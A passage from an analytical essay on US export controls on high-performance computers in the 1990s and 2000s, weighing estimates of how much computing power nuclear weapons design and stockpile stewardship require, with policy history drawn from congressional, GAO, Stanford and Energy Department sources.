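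The spending shows that American weapons scientists valued simulation, but it is weaker evidence that a weapons programme needs it on that scale. Americans had designed their whole arsenal with modest machines. They wanted much faster ones in the 1990s because they had taken on the new job of certifying ageing warheads in detail and with high confidence, without tests. Another government might accept less detail or confidence. The Cox Committee acknowledged that how much HPCs could help China depended partly on its goals and on how much uncertainty about its warheads it would accept.

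Some of the demand for faster computers also reflected preference rather than need. The committee noted that researchers generally find a use for extra computing power, and that many programs will run on a slower machine if the user accepts less detail and a longer wait. Laboratories also buy fast computers to keep expensive staff and facilities from standing idle. This mattered less in China, where salaries were far lower.

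The American example is hard to use as an argument for export controls. According to the committee, American experience showed that three-dimensional modelling of ageing weapons took millions of MTOPS. If China needed that much computing, a 10,000-MTOPS machine did not help it much, and if 10,000 was enough, American spending was a poor guide to China's needs. ASCI was also meant to maintain existing warheads, so its budget was not evidence that computers could replace tests for new ones.

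### Evidence of use, and the case for caution

The Cox Committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work and was almost certain to use American ones for it. Its published report is a declassified version, so the committee may have had evidence it could not print. In that version, it reasoned from China's military aims, how Americans used similar machines, and sales records. It conceded that it had limited information about what China did with the machines.

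Bryen made a stronger claim on less evidence. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in June 1997 that supercomputers would speed up China's design and development work "by many years" and let it develop advanced weapons covertly. At the same hearing he said he knew of no study that had really examined the military effect of the sales, especially for China. He thought it significant that the Chinese Academy of Sciences kept its new supercomputer behind a firewall, since basic research needs no closed network, but many universities and companies that did no secret work also had firewalls. In 1999 he cited a Hong Kong newspaper report that China had simulated launches of its DF-41 missile, and suggested that this was a first result of the computer sales. Simulating a missile's flight is a different problem from simulating its warhead's explosion.

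Bryen wanted the government to do the missing study before it relaxed the limits any further. Milhollin supported tight controls even without a study, because he thought they cost almost nothing. By his count, high-risk countries took 202 of the nearly 4,000 American supercomputers exported in the twenty months from January 1996, or about 5 per cent. One sale the government later blocked was of a $348,000 computer to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he described as part of China's missile programme. By comparison, the manufacturer's new owner, Compaq, had annual revenue of $31 billion. Milhollin wanted a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to a tier 3 country. He also wanted officials to rate a machine by the speed it could reach with extra processors, since a buyer could order a slow version and upgrade it later.

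His estimate of the cost was reasonable for large machines but was becoming outdated for small ones. Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for the computer manufacturers in 1999, said that Apple was losing tens of thousands of sales in one quarter because its new desktop exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Bryen, though alarmed about China, agreed that trying to control desktops was pointless.

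## The case that test data and experience mattered more

Supporters of looser export controls agreed that weapons laboratories used fast computers, but doubted that computers were what Russia and China lacked. They thought a weapons programme depended mainly on measurements from past explosions and on designers who had learned by testing, neither of which American companies could sell.

The case goes back at least to Jack Worlton, a computing specialist who had worked at Los Alamos. In April 1990 an article in The Washington Post (1990) accused a small group of officials of adding to the nuclear threat by exporting supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India. Less than three months later Worlton issued *Some Myths About High Performance Computers*, a technical report on what such machines contributed to nuclear weapon design. Worlton (1981) had already questioned popular beliefs about supercomputers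 in *A Philosophy of Supercomputing*.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the Stanford University study behind the 1996 export limits, cited Worlton for its bluntest claim about nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department paid for the study, and the department's William Reinsch later relied on it when he defended the limits in Congress. Worlton, the Stanford team and Reinsch therefore don't count as three independent opinions, although the team also drew on a 1995 Energy Department paper about supercomputers in weapon design.

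### Warheads designed on slow machines

Goodman and colleagues rejected the "common knowledge" that designing a nuclear weapon took enormous computing power, writing that this "is not and never was true". The Manhattan Project had designed its bombs with mechanical calculators, and Goodman and colleagues thought that people with the right expertise could do so again. Los Alamos also received IBM punched-card machines in April 1944, according to a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi. The scientists did not entirely trust the machines' results, and the hand calculations went on for weeks, with each worker doing a single operation such as adding or cubing.

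Russia and China had moved beyond the first bombs decades earlier, so evidence about modern warheads is more relevant to them. Reinsch (1998), in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, told a Senate subcommittee that many workstations by then had more computing power than Americans had used to develop all the bombs in their arsenal.

He was right about the machines of the mid-1970s. The Cray-1 that Los Alamos used then had a peak speed of 160 million operations a second. By 1995 a workstation built around DEC's Alpha chip was rated at 172 MTOPS, which is roughly comparable. The claim is weaker for the last years of testing. Goodman and colleagues rated a Cray Y-MP of the late 1980s at 500 MTOPS with one processor and 958 with two. By August 1998, Reinsch said, factories were making millions of chips rated at about 500 MTOPS and tens of thousands rated at 1,800. But Cray sold the Y-MP with up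 to eight processors, and an eight-processor model was still more powerful than a 1998 desktop.

Ratings also overstate the performance of cheap machines linked together. Goodman and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 IBM workstations, each rated at about 40 MTOPS. Together, the 16 workstations were rated faster than a single-processor Y-MP, but they took four times as long to do the job. Adding workstations beyond the eighth brought little improvement.

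The W-88 was the most advanced American warhead in the dispute over China. Four specialists, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, replied to the Cox Committee in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), edited by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore laboratory. They wrote that "advanced computers and models were not needed" to design either the W-88 or the W-70. They also said the W-88 design was about thirty years old, which would mean it predated the Cray-1. But the warhead entered service only around 1990, so engineers probably refined it on faster machines.

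Johnston and colleagues accepted that stolen American codes and data could speed up Chinese weapons development, but they thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could give China a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. May and one of the four contributors came from Livermore, one of the laboratories whose security the Cox Committee had criticized, so they had some reason to play down the damage. The dates of the machines independently confirm the point about old computers.

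Still, the history is weaker evidence than Reinsch suggested. Milhollin had argued in 1990 that designers could make up for slow computers with tests, but the test ban removed that option. The American record does not show how much a better computer would help a laboratory that could no longer conduct nuclear tests.

### When computing was the bottleneck

The development of the American hydrogen bomb is the best historical evidence against treating computers as secondary. Fitzpatrick argues in *Teller's Technical Nemeses* that a shortage of computing power was one of the main reasons the United States did not successfully test a hydrogen bomb until 1952.

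Since 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had favoured a scheme called the "Super", but nobody could work out whether it would ignite. Los Alamos tried the calculation on ENIAC in 1945 and 1946. It took up 95 per cent of the machine's control capacity, even though the scientists had reduced the problem to one dimension and left out several physical effects. The result did not settle whether the Super would ignite. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that a hundred people would need four years to do the full calculation by hand.

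Los Alamos began building its own computer, but the project fell far behind schedule. In May 1950 Teller complained to von Neumann that the laboratory was in a "state of phenomenal ignorance" about the Super, and he blamed the lack of fast machines. The delay ended after Stanislaw Ulam and Teller came up with a different design early in 1951, which was also easier to calculate. A group at Princeton did some of the calculations, and the new Los Alamos computer did more in the spring of 1952. The test that November succeeded. Nobody ran a full calculation of the original Super on a computer until the late 1960s.

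Fitzpatrick makes a good case that limited computing power can delay a weapons programme, but the circumstances were extreme. The design was entirely new, nobody had tested anything like it, and ENIAC could store only about 1,000 bits. Russia and China were in a very different position in 1996. The Soviet Union had exploded its first thermonuclear device in 1953 and China in 1967, and any office computer of the 1990s was far more powerful than ENIAC.

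In this episode, the Americans were short of computing power and replaced a scheme they could not calculate with one they could. A laboratory with slow computers in the 1990s might likewise have kept to designs it understood well, even if this made its warheads heavier or less efficient. Export controls could then have made its warheads less advanced without keeping it from having reliable ones.

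### Why test data came first

Goodman and colleagues judged that data from nuclear tests were "more crucial" to a weapons programme than high-performance computers. Weapons codes had to be calibrated against test data, so a laboratory without such data could not have trusted its codes, however fast its computer. They concluded that without test data, no computer then on the market was likely to be enough to design an advanced warhead.

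They wrote that a country needed computing power as well as test data to get beyond a basic weapon. They also expected export controls to keep hindering nuclear states that wanted improved weapons. But elsewhere the study says that nuclear uses could no longer justify the controls. The two statements are consistent only if the second refers to basic weapons. Their argument for it does concern such weapons, since they wrote that nobody could any longer control the computing power needed to design a weapon "that will explode".

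The American designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had the world's fastest computers and the most test data, but tests still surprised them. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual energy release was within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a device released much less energy than predicted, and they never explained why. At other times the code gave the right answer and they did not know why. Without a test, they had no independent way to tell that a calculation was wrong.

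Some American tests served only to improve the codes. According to MacKenzie, between 10 and 30 per cent of American explosions investigated the underlying physics and did not directly try out a weapon. That is roughly 100 to 300 of the 1,030 American tests, or two to seven times as many as China conducted for all purposes. China could hardly have spared many of its tests for research, so its codes were probably based on even less evidence, relative to America's, than the difference in total tests implies.

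### Judgement that designers could not write down

Designers also had to know when to trust a computer's results. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words or symbols and so cannot simply send it to someone else. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this definition from Spinardi and MacKenzie, who contrast tacit knowledge with the explicit knowledge in documents and computer files.

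One of their interviewees had tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook on weapon design and found that he could not. Others said that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers by one estimate and seventy by another. The younger ones took their computer results to colleagues who had been through many tests, and those colleagues judged which parts to trust.

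Buying an American computer did not give a laboratory any of this experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi nevertheless advised readers to take the designers' testimony "with a pinch of salt". Some of it came from a campaign against a test ban, and the designers belonged to an elite whose jobs were at risk. They had also worked mostly on highly refined warheads with little margin for error, where judgement matters most. Larger and simpler weapons leave more room for error.

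The historical record partly supports their account. When the United States opened its second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the staff could read the Los Alamos documents, but few of them had designed a weapon. Their first two tests failed in 1953, and their first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the energy they expected, partly because they had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos. Soviet scientists did set out to copy the first American plutonium bomb, using a detailed description from a spy. They still needed four years, and the head of the project said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

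However, the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, though most of those countries had little personal contact with anyone who had built a bomb. MacKenzie accepts this as evidence against the strongest form of his argument. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed these countries down but did not stop them from building a bomb.

In 1996, Russia and China already had designers who had learned from their own tests. Once those designers retired, their successors would have to train on old records, non-nuclear experiments and simulations. If experience matters as much as the American designers said, a country may increasingly want better computers as it loses that experience.

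### Keeping old warheads

Goodman and colleagues thought fast computers mattered more for maintaining existing warheads than for designing basic ones. They expected states to struggle to stay confident in their stockpiles without testing. Extensive modelling could limit the loss of confidence, but it would require the most powerful computers available.

They added that other countries could choose different safety measures, which might be simpler and need far less computing. They gave no examples, but MacKenzie's point about margins suggests one possibility. A country that accepts heavier warheads with large margins does not have to calculate so exactly how much an old warhead has changed. With slow computers, it would lose some performance and perhaps some confidence in its warheads, but it would keep its deterrent.

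The study also suggested that America's rivals would care less than Americans did about making weapons safer or simulating explosions in place of tests. That soon became doubtful for Russia, whose atomic energy ministry said in 1996 that it wanted American computers to keep its stockpile safe and reliable.

### Were computers a choke point?

Reinsch told the Senate that computers were "not a choke point for military production". A choke point is something a weapons programme cannot do without and cannot readily get elsewhere. He said that computing power beyond a few hundred MTOPS made no significant difference to designing and manufacturing modern weapons, and that software skills, advanced manufacturing, experience of building weapons and good test data mattered much more. He acknowledged that high-performance computers brought "some incremental benefit", as many other goods would.

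Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, supports him on building a first bomb. He lists computational power among the requirements, along with nuclear material, scientists, processing plants, money and a test site. A country that lacked most of these would gain very little from a computer. Russia and China already had nearly all of them, so the useful question was how much a faster computer would add.

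On that question, Reinsch claimed more than his evidence supported. His figure of a few hundred MTOPS was well below the minimum that the Stanford study gave for advanced warheads. He also listed fluid dynamics and particle dynamics, both central to a weapons code, among the few fields where high computing power did matter.

Reinsch also pointed out that the international groups that coordinate export controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods did not restrict computers. He concluded that their members considered computers inessential. The members may just as well have thought computers too hard to control, or left the matter to the United States and Japan, which made nearly all the fastest ones. In 1991 the White House said that both governments regarded supercomputers as a strategic concern, "particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles".

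His department had commercial reasons to favour exports. He told the senators that the relaxed policy affected more than $10 billion of sales, which supported 140,000 jobs a year. But most of his testimony was about whether controls could work. He argued that a well-funded foreign weapons laboratory could get machines well above the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS whatever the rules were. That argument would hold even if he had underestimated how much the machines could help a warhead designer.

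### What the Stanford study left out

The Commerce and Defense Departments had asked the Stanford team to assess what particular countries could do with high-performance computers. GAO found in 1998 that the team had instead discussed only American military uses. The study's principal author replied that the team had too little information for the assessment because the government did not collect it systematically. The study had recommended gathering better data.

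This was a reasonable answer from a small team that had about three months for the whole project and covered three other fields besides nuclear weapons. Goodman and colleagues did include a table that roughly indicated how well selected countries could use such computers. They also warned that their estimates reflected American practice, and that scientists with poor hardware might have found methods that needed less computing. The government had less of an excuse, because it did not use the information its own weapons scientists had gathered on the subject. The Pentagon did not carry out a threat assessment either. A former official told GAO this was because nobody had asked it to.

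The Energy Department's June 1998 study, which Milhollin cited for its view of China, came two and a half years after the limits changed. According to GAO, the department found that the benefit of a computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the laboratory had good, relevant test data. This matched the Stanford team's view of what mattered most.

But the department also thought that data made a computer more useful. After India and Pakistan exploded several devices that May, it judged that they might get more out of fairly modest machines than before. Russia had so much testing experience that computers would contribute less to its programme, although they could increase its confidence in its stockpile. The department expected the greatest effect in China. If it was also right about that, Commerce could not conclude that faster machines would do little there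 just because the Stanford team ranked test data above computers.

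## Estimates of the computing power needed

In December 1997 a House committee told the Energy and Defense Departments to assess the risk of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. The Energy Department, which owns the American weapons laboratories, finished its part in June 1998. Its study found that a computer's value depends on the weapon's complexity and, above all, on test data.

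The department accepted that faster computers could help a weapons programme, but thought the speed a laboratory needed varied enormously by country and warhead. According to GAO, a new nuclear state could probably build only simple weapons, for which a personal computer was adequate. A country that wanted an advanced warhead and had never tested one might need a faster computer than any it could buy.

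### Nine ranges for nine situations

*High Performance Computers*, the chapter on computers in the House Select (Cox) Committee's report, contains a table that quantifies this idea in MTOPS. The figures almost certainly come from the Energy Department's study, because GAO quotes the same range for India and Pakistan from that study.

| | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and ageing weapons |
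|---|---|---|---|
| With test data | 200–400 (United States, Britain, France, Russia, China) | 200–400 (United States, Britain, France, Russia) | 400–10,000 (United States, Britain, France, Russia, China*) |
| With some test data | 400–1,000 (no country) | 1,000–4,000 (China, India, Pakistan) | 4,000–1,000,000 (China†) |
| Without test data | 400–4,000 (North Korea) | 4,000–10,000 (Israel) | More than 1,000,000 (China†) |

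\* Only if China has obtained American or Russian nuclear test codes.
† China has some test data for certain advanced weapons but may have none for others.

The columns run from simple designs to the most demanding ones. Although the committee did not define the middle column, it evidently covers weapons more advanced than a first bomb but less advanced than the compact warheads in the large arsenals. The last column covers both designing an advanced warhead and maintaining an old one.

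The top row covers types of weapon that a country has explored fully, with tests of both new and aged examples. The middle row covers classes of warhead that it has tested one to six times each. The bottom row covers designs with only a few tests to prove the concept, or with no test after the parts had aged for ten years.

That last condition also applies to some American warheads. The W-88 entered service around 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so nobody has exploded one with ten-year-old parts. Read strictly, the condition moved the W-88 from the table's top row to its bottom row in about 2000 and raised the estimate for it above a million MTOPS. The table lists the United States only in the top row, which is inconsistent with the committee's statement that American work on ageing weapons required millions of MTOPS.

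China appears in five of the nine cells, including all three for advanced weapons. The first footnote concerns espionage. If China had stolen American or Russian test codes for a device close to the one it wanted, its requirement for an advanced weapon it had not tested would fall at least a hundredfold, from more than 1,000,000 MTOPS to 10,000 or less. The second footnote means that China's position varied by warhead, so no single figure could describe its computing needs.

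### How complexity and data interact

Test data reduce the computing power needed only slightly for a simple weapon, but greatly for an advanced one. For a simple weapon, the low end of the estimated range is 200 MTOPS for a country with full test data and 400 for a country with none. For an advanced weapon, it rises from 400 to 1,000,000, a 2,500-fold increase. A laboratory could therefore manage with a slow computer if it had either a simple design or plenty of relevant data, and needed an extremely fast one only if it had neither.

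Some of the figures cited as general requirements in the political debate match only one cell of the department's table, which gives estimates for particular circumstances. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department had said that speeds beyond a few hundred MTOPS made no significant difference, which agrees with the table for a country that has full test data and a design short of the most advanced. Gary Milhollin had said that China, India and Pakistan would need about 4,000 MTOPS to improve their bombs, which is the top of a range that starts at 1,000.

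The top row's range of 200–400 MTOPS roughly matches American experience. Figures from Los Alamos and Livermore suggest that a typical large calculation in the last years of testing needed about 110 million operations a second. A vector supercomputer that sustained half its peak speed would have needed a rating of about 220 MTOPS to do this. The department seems to have based its lowest estimates on the machines its own designers had used.

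The figure of a million MTOPS in the bottom right-hand cell was a forecast, because the department had no such experience to draw on. When it finished its study, no American laboratory had simulated even the first stage of a warhead's explosion in three dimensions. The department announced the first such simulation, run on Livermore's Blue Pacific computer, in February 2000, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Nuclear Weapons Simulation Breakthrough* (2000). That simulation covered only the first stage, so a complete model might have needed considerably more than a million MTOPS.

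### The Stanford figures

The 1995 Stanford study used much simpler categories. Goodman and colleagues wrote that a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run "fairly robust" simulations of nuclear weapons if it did nothing else. They wrote that a country could design first-generation weapons with less than 1,500 MTOPS, but needed at least that much for second-generation and later weapons, along with tests to supply data for the codes.

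The two sets of estimates agree better than they first appear to. The Stanford team's figure of 1,500 MTOPS lies within the Energy Department's range for an intermediate weapon with some test data. It is several times the department's figure for a country with full data, but the Stanford team was describing countries that still had to collect test data. The figure's weakness is that it is only a minimum and covers everything from a modest improvement on a first bomb to the most compact thermonuclear warhead. Goodman and colleagues gave no upper figure, but they noted that no existing computer could run a design code based on the most fundamental physics.

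Their study also contains figures of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, which people often quoted in the dispute over exports. Both figures were for military uses other than nuclear weapons. A group of research applications began at about 7,000, and a group of operational ones, such as battlefield surveillance and detailed weather forecasting, began at 10,000. The team thought nuclear weapons no longer needed the most computing power. That judgement was soon out of date, because the American laboratories were about to order machines a hundred times faster for their nuclear work.

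*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), which shares two of its three authors with the earlier study, argued that export controls made sense only under three conditions. An important military problem had to require a fast computer, a country of concern had to be able to pursue that problem, and governments had to be able to control the computer. The paper concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because few applications strongly met all three conditions.

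The first Stanford study predicted that by 1997 nobody would be able to control computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS. If so, controls could no longer restrict the computing power in five of the nine cells in the table of Energy Department figures for nuclear weapons, because those ranges end at 4,000 MTOPS or below. In three more cells, they could restrict only part of the range. Only the range for advanced weapons without test data lies wholly above 7,000 MTOPS, and China is the only country listed in that cell.

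### The range that could simulate "nuclear blasts"

In 2000 the Clinton administration decided to let tier 3 countries buy computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS without a licence. JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes American and Israeli security interests, objected in *Don’t Loosen Supercomputer Export Regulations*. It wrote that a joint study by the Commerce and Defense Departments had found that computers between 10,457 and 21,125 MTOPS could simulate nuclear blasts. The new limit was above that range.

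JINSA did not name the study, but it was most likely the 1998 Stanford follow-up, which GAO describes as sponsored by both departments. The Commerce Department and a Defense official announced its release together. If so, the range came from the same group that had put the minimum for second-generation weapons at 1,500 MTOPS three years earlier.

The range probably describes computers on which Americans had run such simulations, so slower machines might also have worked. The figures are too precise to be estimates of what a nuclear simulation needs, but an official rating for a particular computer can easily run to five digits. The upper figure is very close to the rating of a Cray C90 with all 16 processors, about 21,000 MTOPS. According to the House Select Committee, Pentagon officials had named that machine in 1995 as the most powerful practical one in the Defense Department's research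 laboratories.

The phrase "nuclear blasts" is also ambiguous. It could mean the processes inside an exploding warhead or the explosion's effect on ships and buildings. The second is a different calculation and is of little use in designing a warhead. JINSA's argument depends on the range being a minimum for warhead design, but its article gives no evidence for that.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory about the risks of lifting export controls on computers between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS. The laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information*, dated 10 February 2000, covered the speeds that nuclear design programs needed and the usefulness of each class of machine, from desktop computers to the fastest supercomputers. It also covered clusters, which link many ordinary computers together. The published summary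 lists these topics but gives no thresholds, so it added no figure to the public debate.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ in large part because the slowest machine that will do a job is not the one scientists would like to have. Goodman and colleagues asked military scientists and engineers for "the least computational power that would be sufficient" to run their programs. Most had never thought about it, since their current computer always seemed barely adequate, and the team warned that the answers could be subjective. The designers of the F-22 fighter could probably have used an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but they chose a much faster Cray because it was more economical.

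Weapons laboratories wanted machines far above any of the minimum estimates. In April 1998 the fastest computer in the American stewardship programme ran at 1.8 trillion operations a second, or very roughly 1.8 million MTOPS. The programme's goal was at least 100 trillion by 2004, according to *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998) in Livermore's *Science & Technology Review*. Dan Hoydysh, the computer industry's spokesman, told senators that France had ordered a machine of about 5 million MTOPS for its own stockpile (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000).

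At the same hearing, Milhollin argued that the United States had always used its fastest computers to design nuclear weapons, and that other countries would probably do the same. He may well have been right about what they would choose, but that does not show that they needed such computers. Hoydysh mentioned that Toyota was getting a Fujitsu computer of more than 5 million MTOPS to design cars, which can also be designed without one.

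The number of dimensions explains another large part of the gap. The House Select Committee's figure of a million MTOPS was for complete three-dimensional models, which is probably why the range for advanced weapons with some test data is so wide. The lower end of that range, 4,000 MTOPS, makes sense for two-dimensional work, and the upper end for three-dimensional work. Even a million MTOPS is modest for three dimensions. It allows a hundred times as much computing as a 10,000-MTOPS machine in the same period, enough to extend a two-dimensional grid by only about 100 cells in the third direction.

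None of these public estimates includes the number of runs a laboratory wants or how soon it needs the results. Suppose that each run in a thousand-run study takes 50 hours on the Stanford team's 1,400-MTOPS workstation. To finish within a year, the laboratory would need about 8,000 MTOPS in total, which six such workstations could provide. An official could truthfully give the requirement as 1,400 MTOPS, for a single workstation, or 8,000, for the whole study. An export limit of 2,000 MTOPS would not prevent the study, because each workstation is below the limit.

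The computing power needed also depends on the purpose of the work. The highest American figures came from certification, the formal judgement that a warhead type will work as required. For an ageing warhead, this takes three-dimensional models and many runs with slightly different assumptions, to show how large the error might be. A designer comparing several options needs less computing power because he or she can discard the doubtful ones. The Energy Department's table obscures this difference by putting advanced and ageing weapons in one column.

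A requirement in MTOPS means little unless the type of machine is also given. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, thought that users could link computers with a combined rating of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS and get roughly the performance of a single 20,000-MTOPS machine, but only for a limited set of problems and after six months to a year of effort. The institute gave little evidence for its estimate, citing just four articles. If the estimate is right, a laboratory with a cluster might need two to four times the rating of a laboratory with one large computer to do the same work.

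### A hundred-hour run on a slower machine

A slower computer can in principle do the same calculation in more time. The table below starts with a three-dimensional run that takes 100 hours at 1,000,000 MTOPS. Its figures apply only if every machine works at the same efficiency and has enough memory for the problem.

| Rating of the computer | Time for the same run |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 MTOPS | 100 hours |
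| 85,000 MTOPS | 7 weeks |
| 28,000 MTOPS | 5 months |
| 10,000 MTOPS | 14 months |
| 7,000 MTOPS | 20 months |
| 2,000 MTOPS | 5.7 years |

A single run of this kind would have taken 14 months at 10,000 MTOPS, the rating of the fastest American machines that China had received by 1998. A laboratory that badly wanted one answer might have accepted that wait, although any mistake in the starting data could have wasted the whole run.

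Memory was probably a harder limit than time. A grid of 100 million cells with 100 numbers per cell takes up about 80 gigabytes, at eight bytes a number. Sorting the neutrons by energy and direction takes far more memory. A laboratory can let a slow calculation run longer, but if the problem does not fit in memory, it has to use fewer cells or leave out some of the physics.

Rapid progress in computers also made very long runs pointless. A laboratory that started this calculation on a 2,000-MTOPS machine in January 1996 would have finished in the autumn of 2001. If it had waited and bought an 85,000-MTOPS computer in the spring of 2001, soon after the American limit rose to that level, it would have finished by that summer.

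None of the exported machines was fast enough for a whole design study in three dimensions. A thousand three-dimensional runs would take more than 1,100 years at 10,000 MTOPS. Even a million-MTOPS computer would need over 11 years, which helps to explain why the American laboratories wanted machines a hundred times faster still, which could finish the runs in about six weeks.

### Was any computer too slow to matter?

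The White House did not choose among the estimates when it raised the limits in July 1999. According to its fact sheet, preserved in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment*, the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computers that were useful to the military and those that were not. In his report to Congress that month, the president likewise found no speed too low for significant military use.

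The Cox Committee counted 192 applications that the U.S. Defense Department was running on high-performance computers, 61 of which ran at less than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Energy Department's lowest estimates of the computing power needed for nuclear weapons work were 200 MTOPS, less than the speed of an ordinary desktop computer in 1999.

Even if computers have some military use at every speed, they can be far more valuable at some speeds than at others. Congress had asked how foreign military use of the computers newly freed from export controls would affect American security. GAO found that the president's report did not answer this and instead discussed the economic importance of the computer industry. The report also did not cite the Energy Department's study, completed a year earlier, which had addressed this question for nuclear weapons.

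In the spring of 1999 the Energy Department and the CIA began another study of the impact of computer exports, on the orders of the National Security Council and at the recommendation of the Cox Committee. It was still unfinished that November, and the two agencies do not appear to have published a result. In May 2000 GAO's Harold Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the government had still not explained which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. He added that a proper analysis might find that the serious dangers began at speeds higher than those the government was then controlling.

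## What simulation achieved in the United States and France

The United States and France have kept thermonuclear warheads in service for about thirty years without exploding one. Their programmes are the best public evidence on whether computing can replace tests. Simulation has worked for ageing warheads, and apparently for new ones that stay close to a design the country had already tested. Neither country has deployed a warhead that departs far from its tested designs, so nobody knows whether simulation would be good enough for one.

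### How stockpile stewardship works

During the Cold War the American laboratories introduced a new type of warhead every year or two. Most types did not have to last long, because newer ones replaced them. That ended with the W-88 in 1989, according to the Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Since then the laboratories have had to keep the existing types working indefinitely.

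Each year technicians take a number of warheads apart and look for cracks, corrosion, leaks and loose parts. If a defect might affect the reliability of a whole type, the laboratories open a formal investigation and use their codes to judge how serious it is. The factories can then replace the faulty part. They also refurbish each type on a schedule, in what the government calls a life extension programme.

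Experiments supply measurements that the laboratories once got from nuclear explosions. The United States carried out 34 subcritical experiments between the start of its moratorium in 1992 and May 2024, and officials want to reach three a year by the end of the decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). At Los Alamos, a pair of accelerators takes X-ray pictures of mock warheads as conventional explosive crushes them. At Livermore, the lasers of the National Ignition Facility heat tiny targets until they undergo fusion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said one shot had released a record 8.6 megajoules, about the energy in two kilograms of TNT, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026). Such a shot can check part of a code's physics but not a whole warhead.

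The laboratories also try to reproduce many of their past test explosions with one consistent set of physics, so that they no longer need a special adjustment for each. This work, known as baselining, may involve hundreds of tests, with many runs for each, and is among the heaviest uses of the computers.

To judge whether a warhead will work, scientists compare its margin, meaning how far it is from failing, with the possible error in their calculations. They are confident if the margin is much larger than the error, so they can gain confidence by calculating more accurately or by altering the warhead to increase its margin. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, report their assessments to the president and Congress.

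### What ASCI set out to reach

Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes the 1990s plan as a shift to confidence based on validated simulation. ASCI aimed for a machine of at least 100 teraflops (trillion operations a second) by 2004.

According to the Defense Science Board, planners concluded that the laboratories needed computers 10,000 to 100,000 times more powerful than before. Moving to three dimensions multiplies the work by about 1,000. The cells also have to be about ten times finer to show a crack, and modelling the chemistry of ageing multiplies the work a few times more.

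This estimate holds only if the code uses fine cells near the damage and coarse ones elsewhere. Making the whole grid ten times finer would multiply the work by 10,000 instead of ten, and the laboratories would have needed computers at least ten million times more powerful. The planners had chosen a target that industry could reach within about a decade, and it did. The board estimated that ASCI Purple, a 100-teraflop machine planned for 2005, would be about 10,000 times as powerful as the computers available when stewardship began.

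The programme had more trouble keeping its programmers. In 2002 Livermore and Los Alamos each had about 170 people working on their main weapons codes, and the board expected about 70 at each by 2010. It thought the laboratories could then hardly maintain many of their existing codes, let alone adapt them to much faster machines. The board may not have been impartial, since it recommended a larger budget and one of its two chairmen, Bruce Tarter, had been director of Livermore. But its concern is consistent with the years that ASCI teams had needed to write their codes.

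### What JASON found in 2003

In 2003 the programme's fastest computers were White at Livermore, with a peak of 12.3 teraflops, and ASCI Q at Los Alamos, with 20. The Energy Department was about to buy Red Storm, at 40 teraflops, and Purple. It asked JASON what it would risk by buying them later.

Schwitters and colleagues answered that the laboratories could put off their largest runs at moderate risk. They worried much more about total capacity. Under the department's plan, demand would rise from about twice the supply to 3.5 times in 2006, even with Purple running. Managers had to choose which jobs ran at all. If a simulation came too late, they might order repairs as a precaution, at a cost of $50 million to $100 million, that later proved unnecessary.

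The team calculated that the department, which ran the world's leading weapons programme, could make up most of its shortage of computing power with clusters of standard commercial Intel or AMD processors, at roughly $1 million per teraflop.

Schwitters and colleagues expected the largest jobs to need a petaflop, or 1,000 teraflops, within ten years. Livermore thought a single run for refurbishing the W80 warhead would need several petaflops to finish within two weeks. Schwitters's team did not believe demand would stop there, and said nobody could name a level of computing that would certainly be enough. One planned improvement in the physics would by itself multiply the calculations in each cell by 500.

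Some of the demand for computing came from military requirements left over from the Cold War. The laboratories had to show that warheads would survive nuclear-armed interceptors, the explosions of other American warheads nearby and extreme cold before launch. Simulating these conditions took some of the programme's most demanding computer runs. Schwitters and colleagues suggested that the Pentagon review the requirements, and asked whether simple temperature control could deal with the cold. Part of the United States' need for computing therefore depended on what it chose to require of its warheads.

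The team also rated the underlying science. It had high confidence in the data on nuclear reactions and in the methods for tracking neutrons. It considered the science of how conventional explosives detonate and how materials respond to shock to be immature but advancing quickly. Turbulence and the mixing of materials where they meet were "extremely thorny problems".

They concluded, "No foreseeable calculation can substitute for experiment." An experiment can reveal something that nobody thought to put in the code. They also warned that designers who were always running simulations might stop thinking about the physics, and proposed giving each of them a month a year away from the computer.

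### From a petaflop to El Capitan

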